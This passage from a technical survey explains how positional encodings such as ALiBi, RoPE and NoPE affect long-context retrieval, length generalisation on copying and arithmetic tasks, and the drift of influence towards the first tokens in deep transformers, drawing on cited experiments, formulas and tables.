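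The most direct remedy is to clamp the penalty so that it stops growing just before the threshold, here at 87. Every head then gives every earlier token some weight above zero. Clamping changed neither retrieval nor the results on standard benchmarks, so underflow alone did no measurable harm. This is consistent with the arithmetic, since a clamped token keeps a factor of about $10^{-38}$, and a million of them would add only about $10^{-32}$ to the total weight.

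The models improved when the researchers changed the penalty itself. They replaced the distance with its logarithm, as in KERPLE, but fixed the slopes in advance:

$$\text{penalty} = m_h \ln(1+d), \qquad m_h = \frac{9.2}{\ln(1+\delta_h)}$$

Here $\delta_h$ is a target distance, which doubles with each head, from 32 tokens for the first to 8,192 for the ninth. Each head's weight factor falls to $e^{-9.2}$, or about 1/10,000, at its target distance. They also applied soft capping, which smoothly compresses large scores so that all scores stay between −50 and 50.

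With all three changes, the passkey score beyond the training length rose from 0.05 to 0.98, and the single-needle score rose from 0.13 to 0.58. The next table, calculated from the two formulas, suggests why the logarithm helps.

| Distance | ALiBi, gentlest head | Logarithmic, gentlest head | ALiBi, steepest head | Logarithmic, steepest head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 6.3 |
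| 100 | 0.4 | 4.7 | 71 | 12 |
| 2,048 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 1,448 | 20 |
| 4,096 | 16 | 8.5 | 2,896 | 22 |
| 8,192 | 32 | 9.2 | 5,793 | 24 |

At the training length, ALiBi's gentlest head and the gentlest logarithmic head have almost the same penalty. In ALiBi's gentlest head, a token 2,048 places back needs a content score of about 13.5 to hold half the weight if all more recent tokens have content scores of 0. At 4,096 places back it needs 21.5, which is 8 points more than training ever required in that head. The logarithmic penalty rises by only 0.7 between those two distances. Even the steepest logarithmic head could attend to text thousands of tokens back if the match were very strong.

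The matched slopes also keep distant tokens from outweighing near ones. Recent tokens keep a stable share of attention when a head's power-law exponent is above 1. Every head meets this condition, with exponents ranging from 2.63 down to 1.02 for the gentlest slope, which is barely above the threshold.

An earlier version of the paper, which averaged three runs, also included a model with logarithmic distances and ALiBi's usual slopes, which make all the exponents less than 1. That model scored 0.79 on passkeys beyond the training length but only 0.03 on needles, where ALiBi scored 0.20. One possible reason is that fewer tokens compete with the passkey in repetitive filler than with the needle in a real document.

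In that earlier version, however, the combination of logarithmic distances, matched slopes and soft capping scored 0.00 on both tests beyond the training length. The earlier slope formula uses the underflow threshold, about 92, where the later formula uses 9.2. This makes the slopes ten times as steep, which could explain the reversal, but the large gains would be more convincing if another group reproduced them.

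Validation loss would not have identified the combined model as the better retriever, because the loss was slightly lower for ALiBi (2.846 versus 2.856, a difference of about 1% in perplexity).

### Why both steep and gentle heads matter

Schröder and colleagues disabled each of the nine heads in turn, in all 30 layers, to find out which ones retrieval depends on. The last column gives average accuracy on three language tests, such as choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair.

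| Disabled head | Passkey, within 2,048 | Passkey, beyond | Needle, within 2,048 | Needle, beyond | Language tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 53.9% |
| Steepest (slope 0.71) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 40.8% |
| Middle (1/16) | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 51.1% |
| Second gentlest (1/128) | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 49.7% |
| Gentlest (1/256) | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 51.3% |

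There is fairly strong evidence that the gentle heads do something for retrieval that the middle head does not. Disabling the middle head hurt the language tests as much as disabling the gentlest one, but it hardly changed retrieval. Oddly, the second gentlest head mattered more than the gentlest.

The result for the steepest head is harder to interpret because language accuracy fell by 13 points. The model may have failed to retrieve the fact because it could no longer process text properly.

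Retrieval could still plausibly need a steep head, because to repeat a code, the model has to find where it occurred and copy its characters in order. A steep head in an early layer can add to each token information about the token just before it. After the model has produced "4", a gentle head in a later layer can attend to a token that followed a "4" and copy it. Without the steep head, the gentle one could find the code but might copy its digits out of order.

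Schröder and colleagues also trained a model whose slopes they chose so that no head would go blind before 2,048 tokens. In the three-run version, it did better than ALiBi on passkeys, by 5 points within the training length and 9 points beyond it. It did worse on single needles, scoring 0.48 against ALiBi's 0.68 within the training length and 0.02 against 0.20 beyond it.

They attribute the weakness to the lack of steep heads, but this model also lacks very gentle ones. Its slopes all lie between about 0.021 and 0.043, so even its gentlest head is more than five times as steep as ALiBi's gentlest. The bias alone halves a token's weight every 16 to 33 tokens of distance. The experiment shows that avoiding underflow is a poor way to choose slopes, but it doesn't show whether the weakness comes from the lack of steep heads or the lack of gentle ones.

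Models with RoPE also concentrate retrieval in a few heads. In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) examined four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and looked for heads whose largest attention weight often fell on the needle. Between 4% and 9% of heads qualified. Switching off all 87 of these heads in one model lowered its needle accuracy from 100% to 0%, while switching off 87 random heads had no effect.

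Within these heads, retrieval relied mostly on the slowly rotating pairs. Removing the 32 slowest of 128 dimensions cut accuracy to 18%, compared with 98% after removing 32 random ones. In both ALiBi and RoPE, retrieval depends on the parts of the network where distance changes the score least.

### Passing a fact from layer to layer

A model can also retrieve a fact from beyond the range of any single head by moving it in stages over several layers. Schröder and colleagues used this to explain why a model with only steep slopes, from about 0.17 to 0.68, performed poorly but did not fail completely.

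With a slope of 0.17, a single jump of 2,048 tokens incurs a penalty of about 350 points, which no realistic content match can offset. Thirty layers could cover the same distance in jumps of about 68 tokens, each with a penalty of under 12 points. The penalties still add up to about 350, but the content match in each layer has to offset only one of them. But each layer also mixes the fact with other material, so some of it is likely to get lost.

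If relaying matters, deeper networks should retrieve better. Schröder and colleagues built shallower and deeper versions of the standard ALiBi model with roughly the same number of parameters.

| Layers | Passkey, within 2,048 | Passkey, beyond | Needle, within 2,048 | Needle, beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
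| 45 | 0.91 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

Passkey scores rose with depth, as the relay account predicts. The 0.24 is an average over very uneven runs, with a standard deviation of 0.34. Needle scores stopped improving at 30 layers. Passkeys may depend more on relaying, because the passkey is always at the start of the text and a needle can be anywhere. But depth could also help in other ways, and the experiment didn't trace the path of the information.

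### RoPE in small and large models

The 148-million-parameter RoPE model had the lowest validation loss of any model, at 2.842, but failed to retrieve facts beyond its training length. RoPE can still be a reasonable choice for large models, because its retrieval within the training length improves greatly with scale.

In Shin's experiments, the larger RoPE model found clearly more hidden numbers at the training length than the smaller one. *LeRoPE* (2026) reports that at 2.5 billion parameters, finding a single needle within the training length was so easy that the test no longer distinguished between models. With up to 31 misleading key-value pairs in the test, a version of RoPE with learned frequencies did better than standard RoPE.

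Making the model larger doesn't remove the failure beyond the training length. Bianchessi and colleagues tested a 1.1-billion-parameter RoPE model with Scalable Softmax on finding a number hidden in filler text. It succeeded 68% of the time at about 2,000 tokens and 30% at 4,000. Their 120-million-parameter RoPE model did better at both lengths, although only the larger model had trained briefly on 1,024-token texts.

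Developers can avoid the problem by training on longer texts. *Positional Encoding via Token-Aware Phase Attention* describes a RoPE model trained for another 5 billion tokens on sequences of 32,000 tokens. After this training, the model retrieved between 95 and 100 of 100 needles at every tested length up to 32,000 tokens, and none at 64,000. Results from a small model trained on 2,048 tokens are weak evidence of how well a model trained on longer sequences retrieves within its training length.

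Gelberg and colleagues take the opposite approach and remove RoPE after training. They argue that a model learns faster with position information but doesn't need it afterwards. Brief further training at the original length lets the model adapt to relying on the causal mask alone for word order. In their tests, these models retrieved needles from texts twice that length much better than RoPE models with rescaled frequencies did.

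## Copying, arithmetic and other tasks where distant tokens matter as much as near ones

In algorithmic tasks such as copying a list or adding two numbers, nearly every input token affects the answer, so a model can't succeed by concentrating on recent text. In a passkey test, by contrast, the model needs one distant fact and the rest of the text is padding.

### What exact tasks demand

Parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones, is the extreme case because flipping any single bit reverses the answer. A model that ignores the first bit of a random string does no better than guessing. A head that gives all tokens the same score can average $N$ bits, but one flipped bit changes that average by only $1/N$, so the difference that later layers must detect shrinks as strings grow. In an ALiBi head with a slope of 1/2, the distance penalty leaves the first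 of 40 bits with about a billionth of the weight.

In copying, the distance to the needed token depends on the length of the input. If a list of $n$ words and a marker come before the copy, the model has to retrieve each word from $n$ places back. Training on lists of up to 20 words therefore never requires the model to look back 40 places. When the model reverses a list, the distance also grows within the answer, in steps of 2, from 1 for the first word to $2n-1$ for the last.

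*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, argues that ALiBi's penalty harms addition because a carry can travel from the last digit to the first. Long carries are rare in random sums, though. An incoming carry continues past a column only if the two digits there add to 9, which happens one time in ten, so it crosses five columns once in 100,000. Lining up the digits is a more common difficulty. When a plus sign separates two $n$-digit numbers, the digits of each column are $n+1$ tokens apart, so this distance grows with the input, as it does in copying.

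Researchers usually count an answer as correct only if every token is right. A model with 99% accuracy per token and independent errors would copy 67% of 40-token lists correctly and almost no 1,000-token lists.

### The 2023 comparison and what followed

Kazemnejad and colleagues compared five encodings on ten tasks in 2023. Eight were copying, reversing, addition, parity, sorting, summing digits, evaluating polynomials and following chains of variable assignments. The other two, SCAN and PCFG, were older benchmarks in which a model turns commands into output sequences. For each task and encoding, they trained decoders with 107 million parameters from scratch, using three random seeds. Most training inputs had up to 20 items and test inputs had up to 40.

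Most models were nearly perfect at the trained lengths. On longer inputs, NoPE had the best average rank, followed by T5's bias, ALiBi, RoPE and sinusoidal vectors, with the last two close together. Average ranks don't measure how large the differences in performance were.

To explain NoPE's success, Kazemnejad and colleagues combined measurements with their proof that a NoPE decoder can recover positions and distances. In the proof, a later layer puts $(1, -i)$ into two entries of the query at position $i$ and $(j, 1)$ into the same entries of the key at position $j$. These entries contribute

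$$1 \cdot j + (-i) \cdot 1 = -(i-j)$$

to the dot product, which is ALiBi's linear penalty. A NoPE model could therefore learn ALiBi's bias in some heads and leave it out of others.

In trained models, NoPE's attention patterns were most similar to those of T5's bias and least similar to those of RoPE and sinusoidal vectors. This evidence is fairly weak because the measure used only the most similar pair of heads in each layer. When the models wrote out intermediate steps for addition, heads with NoPE and T5's bias attended to both near and distant tokens, while ALiBi's attended mostly to near ones. Writing out the steps helped on addition but on none of the other tasks where it was tried.

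In the ALiBi head with the smallest slope, the penalty at a distance of 100 tokens is only 0.4 points, so the penalty alone can't have prevented the model from attending to the needed tokens in most of these tasks. But under the standard slopes for 12 heads, eight heads have half-lives of 11 tokens or less, which leaves four heads per layer for more distant tokens.

The ranking may also matter less for large pretrained models. Kazemnejad and colleagues later pretrained three 1.3-billion-parameter models on 1,024-token sequences of code, one each with ALiBi, RoPE and NoPE. After fine-tuning on the same tasks, all three performed identically, because even the longest test inputs were far shorter than the pretraining sequences. ALiBi's perplexity on code rose steeply from about 1,600 tokens, roughly 1.5 times the training length, which is also where Schröder and colleagues found spikes in released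 models.

Later comparisons of small models don't agree on which encoding is best. In *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines* (2026), ALiBi was the most robust on a different set of algorithmic tasks, followed closely by FIRE, while NoPE trailed both and RoPE did poorly. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson found that different tasks need different encodings. Results also depend on the random seed, a fragility for which Singh and colleagues cite *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024). The finding that RoPE does poorly after ordinary training on short inputs has held up better than the finding that NoPE does best.

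### Finding the next token to copy

An attention head can't copy by position alone if its positional scores depend only on distance. Han, Chai and Wang (2026) proved this in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* for heads whose positional scores are highest at a single distance. Such a head selects the same distance in a long text as in a short one, but copying and reversing require distances that change with the text's length.

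An ALiBi head is even more limited because its positional scores fall linearly with distance, so from position alone it can select only the current token. Singh and colleagues' ALiBi head nevertheless learned to copy the previous token. Han and colleagues attribute such cases to content. For example, a head could learn to give a low score to any token that matches the query's own token, leaving the previous token with the highest score.

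A model can also copy text from any distance by matching content, the same kind of lookup that could let it repeat a hidden code. To continue "c a t" in a copy of "c a t d o g", the model finds the earlier "a t" and outputs the letter that followed it, "d".

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, designed an encoding for this method, called Hard-ALiBi. Some heads have hard windows of one token, two tokens, three tokens and so on. The other heads have no penalty at all. The proof that this arrangement can copy uses two layers:

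1. The windowed heads in the first layer compute averages of the latest tokens, and the network recovers individual tokens by subtraction. If the latest three tokens have the values 2, 5 and 8, the three-token average is 5 and the two-token average is 6.5. Then 3 × 5 − 2 × 6.5 = 2, the value of the token two places back.
2. The network stores the preceding few tokens as the key at each position and the token itself as the value. In the second layer, an unpenalised head uses the latest few tokens as its query, finds the matching key and retrieves the token stored there.

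Jelassi and colleagues trained models with about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 50 letters. With Hard-ALiBi, the models copied strings of up to 1,000 letters almost perfectly. The best version had six windowed heads and ten unpenalised heads per layer. On long strings, ordinary ALiBi and NoPE did much worse than Hard-ALiBi but far better than RoPE.

The trained models seem to use the method in the proof. When Jelassi and colleagues placed the same sequence of letters in a string twice, accuracy hardly changed for sequences of up to four letters and fell for sequences of five or more. A model that looks up the latest five letters should fail this way, because those letters match both occurrences and don't determine which one to continue from.

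Their proof shows that a random string of $L$ letters, drawn from an alphabet of size $D$, contains a repeated sequence of $n$ letters with probability at most $L^2 D^{-n}$. For 1,000 letters, an alphabet of 26 and sequences of five, the probability is at most about 8%, so matching five-letter sequences is enough to copy most of these strings. With an alphabet of two symbols, keeping the bound below 10% at the same length requires sequences of at least 24 symbols.

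That helps explain why binary strings are much harder to copy. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) trained one-layer and 12-layer models on these strings, using eight random seeds for each encoding. The standard encodings, including ALiBi, did not work reliably beyond the training length. Variants of RoPE that treat text as two-dimensional did substantially better.

### How the target's weight erodes

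Singh and colleagues proved that when position affects attention scores only through distance, a rule for selecting a token transfers exactly to longer texts. A head that gives its highest score to the token two places back continues to do so, unless a newly available distance scores higher. The rule does not determine how much weight the selected token gets.

Suppose the target's score is $a$ points above those of $N$ equal distractors. After the softmax, its weight is

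$$w = \frac{e^{a}}{e^{a}+N}$$

The weight shrinks as $N$ grows. This is called dilution, and Scalable Softmax is designed to offset it. To keep the weight constant, the lead has to grow by 2.3 points each time the number of distractors increases tenfold.

Most distractors are weaker than the strongest one, so assuming they all match it gives a minimum for the target's weight. In one of Singh and colleagues' RoPE heads, the strongest distractor scored 2.3 points below the target. This gives a minimum weight of 17% in a 48-token text, but the measured weight was 69%. With the network's width split among four heads, the measured weight was only 30%. T5's bias lost accuracy faster than RoPE, falling to 44% at 48 tokens, because all distant tokens share one bias.

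A distance penalty changes this calculation by weakening the distractors as well as the target. In a text of $T$ tokens, a target $d$ places back gets the weight

$$w = \frac{e^{a-md}}{e^{a-md}+\sum_{j\neq d} e^{-mj}}$$

where $j$ runs over the distances of all the other tokens. The table uses a lead of 6 points and ALiBi's gentlest slope, 1/256.

| Tokens in the text | No penalty | ALiBi, target 5 places back | ALiBi, target halfway back |
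|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 83% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 29% | 61% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 4% | 61% | about 0.0000005% |

The penalty almost entirely prevents dilution when the target is near, because it removes most of the distractors that a longer text adds, but when the target is distant, it does more harm than dilution does.

The penalty helps when the target's decay factor, $e^{-md}$, is larger than the average factor over the whole text. At a slope of 1/256, the target must be closer than 48 tokens in a text of 100 tokens, about 350 in a text of 1,000 and about 940 in a text of 10,000.

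Because the decay curve is convex, its average is always higher than its value at the midpoint. A linear penalty therefore reduces the weight of any target at least halfway back, whatever the slope. In copying, the target is always at least halfway back. It is the first token of the text when the copy begins and about halfway back when the copy ends.

A higher content score can offset the penalty, but training on short strings doesn't require one. The head with the weakest penalty subtracts 0.2 points from the score of a token 50 places back and 3.9 from one 1,000 places back. This could explain why ordinary ALiBi gets gradually worse on long strings. Hard-ALiBi's unpenalised heads avoid this problem, but they are still subject to dilution.

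NoPE has no penalty either, and it also fails on sufficiently long texts. In *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024) link the failure to attention becoming distracted. They extended NoPE's range substantially by tuning each head's temperature, which rescales the head's scores and can make the softmax more selective.

### Training on the distances of longer texts

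An ALiBi model also has to handle penalties larger than any it trained with. Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, simulate those penalties during training. Their method, RFS, draws a random number between 0 and a fixed limit $R$ for each training token, sorts the numbers and uses them as positions. At test time the positions are evenly spaced:

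$$p_i = R\,\frac{2i-1}{2\max(n_{\text{train}},\,n_{\text{test}})}$$

Suppose training inputs have 20 tokens and $R$ is 40. Ordinary ALiBi never applies a penalty for more than 19 steps during training, but RFS can place two tokens almost 40 steps apart. In a test input of 40 tokens, neighbouring tokens are one step apart, so the penalties are the same as in ordinary ALiBi and only the training differs. An input of 80 tokens would also fit, with half a step between neighbours.

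Shimizu and colleagues tested RFS on seven tasks from the 2023 comparison or close variants of them. It helped models with sinusoidal vectors and RoPE most. On copying, models using sinusoidal vectors with RFS were about 80% accurate at twice the training length, while NoPE models were only about 20% accurate at 1.5 times the training length. Models using RoPE with RFS averaged 83.7% accuracy on inputs longer than those in training.

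Positions have to be spaced the same way in training and at test time. When Shimizu and colleagues drew RoPE's training positions from a bell curve but kept the test positions evenly spaced, accuracy on longer inputs fell to zero. Spacing the test positions along the same bell curve raised it to 81.9%.

In the ALiBi experiments, $R$ was the length of the longest input in the dataset. RFS improved ALiBi on every task, but by less than it improved the other two encodings. ALiBi with RFS still did worse than NoPE on reversing, addition, SCAN and repeating a single word the right number of times. Unfamiliar penalties therefore explain only part of ALiBi's difficulty. The dilution calculation suggests that another part comes from the penalty itself, which lowers the weight of a distant target even if the model has trained with it.

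### Which tasks should generalise in theory

In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked which tasks a transformer could learn from short examples under ideal conditions. They assumed a learner that fits all inputs up to length $n/2$ exactly and picks the simplest solution. Their measure of simplicity penalises, among other things, positional scores between distant tokens, which short inputs may never test.

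For large enough $n$, this learner is provably also correct up to length $n$ if one fixed algorithm solves the task at every length and uses position only through short fixed distances, such as "the previous token", and repeating patterns, such as "every second token". The algorithm can still match content at any distance.

A small programming language called C-RASP describes many of these algorithms. Its main operation counts how many tokens so far meet a condition. A C-RASP program can decide whether a string has more ones than zeros by comparing two counts, but none can compute parity. The theory covers copying if no symbol repeats, because the model can then find its place from the current symbol alone.

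Algorithms of this restricted kind cannot copy arbitrary strings or add long numbers. Huang and colleagues proved that such an algorithm, given a text of $2N$ tokens, needs only on the order of $\log N$ bits from the first half to process the second, but copying a random string requires information about all $N$ tokens. The Hard-ALiBi results are compatible with this limit, since the models could copy long strings only when no sequence of about five letters repeated.

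Huang and colleagues trained models with either learned position vectors or no positional encoding (NoPE) on lengths up to 50 and tested them on lengths up to 150. The theory correctly predicted success and failure on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 simple formal languages. Models with learned vectors generalised on the 13 languages for which the researchers had found a C-RASP program and failed on the other four.

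The theory doesn't cover ALiBi, whose penalty keeps growing instead of ending at a fixed distance. It also assumes that scores grow with the logarithm of the text's length, much as in Scalable Softmax. According to *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), C-RASP is the most predictive account so far, but there is no general way to compute how long the training inputs must be.

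A recency bias could help with one of the four failed languages, whose strings contain the letters a, b and e. The model must decide whether the last letter other than e is a b. If a and b have equal content scores, any slope above $\ln 2$, about 0.69, gives the latest a or b more weight than all earlier ones together. ALiBi's steepest slope in a 16-head model is 0.71, just above this threshold. However, the signal would fade as more e's followed, and Huang and colleagues did not test ALiBi.

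Altabaa and colleagues compared C-RASP and six other theories with trained transformers and found that none predicted all the results. C-RASP classes a task that chains several content lookups as hard, because its counting operation can't represent attention that depends on a match between query and key. But small transformers learned the task and generalised to longer inputs.

The transformers could not fit even the training examples for parity, which points to an optimisation problem rather than the reasons most of the theories give. Failure on longer parity strings is therefore weak evidence about how well a positional encoding generalises.

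## From one layer to a whole network: recency against the pull of the first tokens

ALiBi's penalty makes each head favour recent tokens, but a deep network can still depend heavily on the first ones. From the second layer on, attention works on vectors that already contain information from earlier tokens. A token can therefore influence the output indirectly, through the tokens that come after it, and early tokens have more of these than late ones.

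### Multiplying two attention matrices

Take an ALiBi head with a slope of 1/2 and three tokens with equal content scores, and write its attention weights as a matrix with one row per query. If two such layers follow each other and nothing else in the network matters, the product of their matrices gives each input token's share of each output:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.378&0.622&0\\0.186&0.307&0.506\end{pmatrix}^2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.613&0.387&0\\0.397&0.347&0.257\end{pmatrix}$$

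The first token's share of the last token's output rises from 0.186 after one layer to 0.397 after two, the largest share of the three tokens. The upper layer can attend to the first token directly (0.186), or indirectly through the second token (0.307 × 0.378 = 0.116) or the last token (0.506 × 0.186 = 0.094), which both attended to the first in the lower layer. The last token's own share comes by only one route, attending to itself in both layers (0.506 × 0.506 = 0.257).

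Under the causal mask the first token attends only to itself, so whatever influence reaches it stays there. Further layers continue the shift:

| Layers | Share of first token | Share of second | Share of third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.186 | 0.307 | 0.506 |
| 2 | 0.397 | 0.347 | 0.257 |
| 4 | 0.711 | 0.223 | 0.066 |
| 8 | 0.947 | 0.048 | 0.004 |

### Convergence on the first token

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that this happens in general in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*. They treat the mask as a directed graph, with an arrow from token $j$ to token $i$ whenever $i$ may attend to $j$. A path through the network takes one step along these arrows per layer, and a step may stay at the same token. The sum of the weights of all paths from $j$ to $i$ equals the $(i, j)$ entry of the product of the layers' attention matrices.

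With a causal mask and no positional encoding, the first token's share of every output approaches 1 as layers are added. The proof assumes that the query and key matrices are bounded and that the value matrices don't make the token vectors grow without limit. Scores then stay within a fixed range, so every allowed pair of tokens gets at least some minimum weight $\epsilon$. At each layer, the influence held by token $j$ and everything after it loses at least $(j-1)\epsilon$ of its size to the tokens before $j$. For some constant $C$, the share of any token after the first is therefore at most

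$$C\,\big(1-(j-1)\,\epsilon\big)^{t}$$

where $t+1$ is the number of layers. This guarantees the eventual outcome but says little about a real network. In a text of 1,000 tokens, $\epsilon$ can't exceed 0.001, so the limit for the second token may shrink by only 0.1% per layer.

A sliding window slows the convergence, but influence still concentrates on the first token. With a window of 101 tokens, the first token's influence takes ten layers to reach token 1,001, and the rate of convergence depends on the ratio of text length to window size. If the first $K$ tokens form a prefix that every token can attend to, influence converges on those $K$ tokens as a group.

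### ALiBi's penalty over several layers

For an ALiBi-type penalty with one slope $m$, Wu and colleagues show that the share of a token $x$ places back is proportional, up to constant factors, to

$$\binom{t+x}{x}\,e^{-mx}$$

The first factor is the number of paths. With two layers ($t=1$), there are three paths to a token two places back, two to the previous token and one to the current token, as in the example. The second factor is the same for every path, because the steps of a path always add up to $x$ and their decay factors multiply to $e^{-mx}$. Splitting a long distance into several steps therefore adds no penalty, and the number of ways to split it grows with both distance and depth.

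The product of the two factors peaks at a distance of about $t/(e^m-1)$ tokens:

| Slope | Peak with 1 layer | With 12 layers | With 30 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 17 | 45 |
| 1/16 | 0 | 171 | 450 |
| 1/256 | 0 | 2,810 | 7,410 |

The constant factors can differ between positions and grow with depth, so these peaks are only approximate for a trained model. When content scores are equal and the text is very long, the formula is exact up to a constant factor. In that case, each layer moves the average source of information back by $1/(e^m-1)$ tokens, which is 1.5 tokens at a slope of 1/2 and about 255 at 1/256. If the text is shorter than the distance to the peak, the influence concentrates at the start of the text. Real ALiBi models also mix slopes, so a path can take one long step through a head with a small slope and short steps through heads with large slopes.

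Wu and colleagues derive a similar formula for RoPE, with a much weaker decay. They assume that the model uses only slowly rotating pairs and that queries and keys start out almost aligned. The opposed clusters of queries and keys found in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and OLMo 7B don't fit the second assumption.

To test the theory, the researchers trained small attention-only networks with one head per layer. The input was a list of eight labelled items, followed by another item whose label the network had to find in the list. In training, the matching item was equally likely to be at any position in the list. In the tests, they put the same two items in two positions and swapped them, so any difference in accuracy came from position alone. Deeper networks favoured earlier positions more, whatever the encoding. RoPE reduced this preference, and an ALiBi-type penalty with a slope of 0.8 reduced it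 considerably more.

### Residual connections

Large trained models do not become dependent on the first token alone, although some have 80 layers. Wu and colleagues listed this mismatch as an open problem, according to Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*. Their answer is the residual connection, a standard part of a transformer layer that the matrix product leaves out. It adds a layer's input to its output, so each token's vector passes upwards directly and attention only contributes an update. They write one layer as

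$$R^{(t)}=(1-\lambda_t)\,I+\lambda_t A^{(t)}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every token where it is, and $\lambda_t$ is the share that attention contributes in layer $t$. Applying this to the three-token example with $\lambda_t = 1/4$ in every layer gives these shares of the last token's output:

| Layers | Share of first token | Share of second | Share of third |
|---|---|---|---|
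| 4 | 0.192 | 0.217 | 0.591 |
| 8 | 0.377 | 0.275 | 0.349 |
| 32 | 0.913 | 0.072 | 0.015 |

At eight layers the profile is U-shaped, with the middle token weakest, even though the penalty in every layer favours recent tokens. Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that each additional layer with a causal mask moves influence towards the start, while stronger residual connections and any encoding that favours near tokens move it towards the end. The proofs require that later queries attend, on the whole, to later positions. The researchers found that averaged attention almost never broke this condition in the ALiBi models they examined.

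Residual connections alone do not prevent collapse, as the last row of the table shows. Influence still converges on the first token if the sum of all the $\lambda_t$ grows without limit, which it does for any fixed positive share. If the sum stays finite, later tokens keep some influence at any depth. A real model has a finite number of layers, so this theorem doesn't settle its behaviour. That depends on how much attention its layers add in total, which is 2 in the eight-layer example and 8 in the 32-layer one.

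### Comparison with measured influence

Herasimchyk and colleagues compared these predictions with ten released models, five using ALiBi (from the BLOOM, MPT and Falcon families) and five using RoPE in all or most layers. They estimated $\lambda_t$ for each layer from the sizes of the attention output and the vectors it was added to. For the ALiBi models they set all content scores to zero, which left only the mask, the slopes and the residual connections. They measured each input token's actual influence by the gradient of the predicted token's probability with respect to that input token, averaged over about 1,000 texts of 256 tokens.

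The error is the average distance that influence would have to move to turn the predicted profile into the measured one, as a fraction of the text's length. Across the ten models and three text collections, the error averaged 0.62 with attention alone, 0.60 with a fixed $\lambda_t$ of 1/2, and 0.09 with the estimated values. For the ALiBi models on educational web text, errors ranged from 0.02 for MPT-30B to 0.15 for MPT-7B. In the measured profiles of Falcon-RW-7B and Qwen3-8B, both ends of the text had more influence than the middle.

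This is strong evidence that residual connections keep real models from collapsing, because the prediction for ALiBi models doesn't depend on the content of the texts. A second measure of influence, which blanks out one token at a time, gave an average error of 0.10.

The exact values of $\lambda_t$ are less certain. A simpler estimate raised the average error to 0.24 but worked better for three of the five ALiBi models. On texts of 2,048 tokens, the advantage over a fixed share of 1/2 nearly disappeared for BLOOM-7B1 (0.14 against 0.15) and MPT-7B (0.16 against 0.18). It remained large for the deeper models.

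The researchers also multiplied the attention output in six models by 0.8 or 1.2. Weaker attention should shift influence from the start of the text to the end, and stronger attention should do the reverse. All 24 measured changes went in the predicted direction, but most were much smaller than predicted, and four were too small to distinguish from zero. With weaker attention, the last 26 tokens of MPT-7B's input should have gained 8.9 percentage points of influence but gained only 1.6.

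Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, argues that the causal mask and residual connections alone produce the U shape before training starts. The calculation covers uniform attention with a constant residual share. Herasimchyk and colleagues point out that the resulting curve falls steadily from the first token and spikes only at the last, without the broad rise towards the end that they found in trained models.

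### The start, middle and end of a prompt

A U-shaped influence profile resembles a weakness of language models called "lost in the middle". Nelson Liu and colleagues reported in 2023 that models answering questions from several documents were less accurate when the relevant information was in the middle of the prompt than when it was at either end. Herasimchyk and colleagues have not tested whether the influence profile causes this drop in accuracy.

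In recent models the effect can be small. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that document through five positions. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. With 500 questions per language, 2.1 points is about ten questions, and the best and worst of five measurements would differ somewhat even if position had no effect. Gaps were a little larger in other languages, averaging 4.6 points in Arabic and Spanish.

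A harder test produced far larger differences. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school mathematics problem in the middle or at the end of long filler text. When the filler was 64,000 tokens of other problems with worked solutions, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems placed at the end and 8% of those in the middle. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored only 4 points lower in the middle than at the end, and three other models scored no lower. But when the filler problems had no solutions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and three other newer models scored between 16 and 56 points lower in the middle.

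In this test, the target problem's position among filler problems varies, so a model may fail by answering a filler problem instead. In the first five models tested, 76% of wrong answers to target problems in the middle matched the answer to a filler problem, compared with 22% for those at the end. At 8,000 tokens, repeating the target problem at the end restored accuracy to within 4 points in all nine models. The test included no target problems at the start of the prompt, so it shows an advantage for the end but cannot establish a full U shape.

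The pattern also depends on the task. In *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for long texts, accuracy on tasks about words and paragraphs was lowest in the middle of the text. Most models restored missing sentences best in the middle, apparently because they relied on overlapping words and simple connectives. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) note in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* that some models favour the start and others the end, and that the preference changes with the length of the text.

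### Separating mask, encoding and training data

Wu and colleagues' small networks most clearly separate the effects of the mask and the encoding. Without either, a network could not distinguish positions. Adding the causal mask biased it towards the start, and the ALiBi-type penalty shifted that bias towards recent items.

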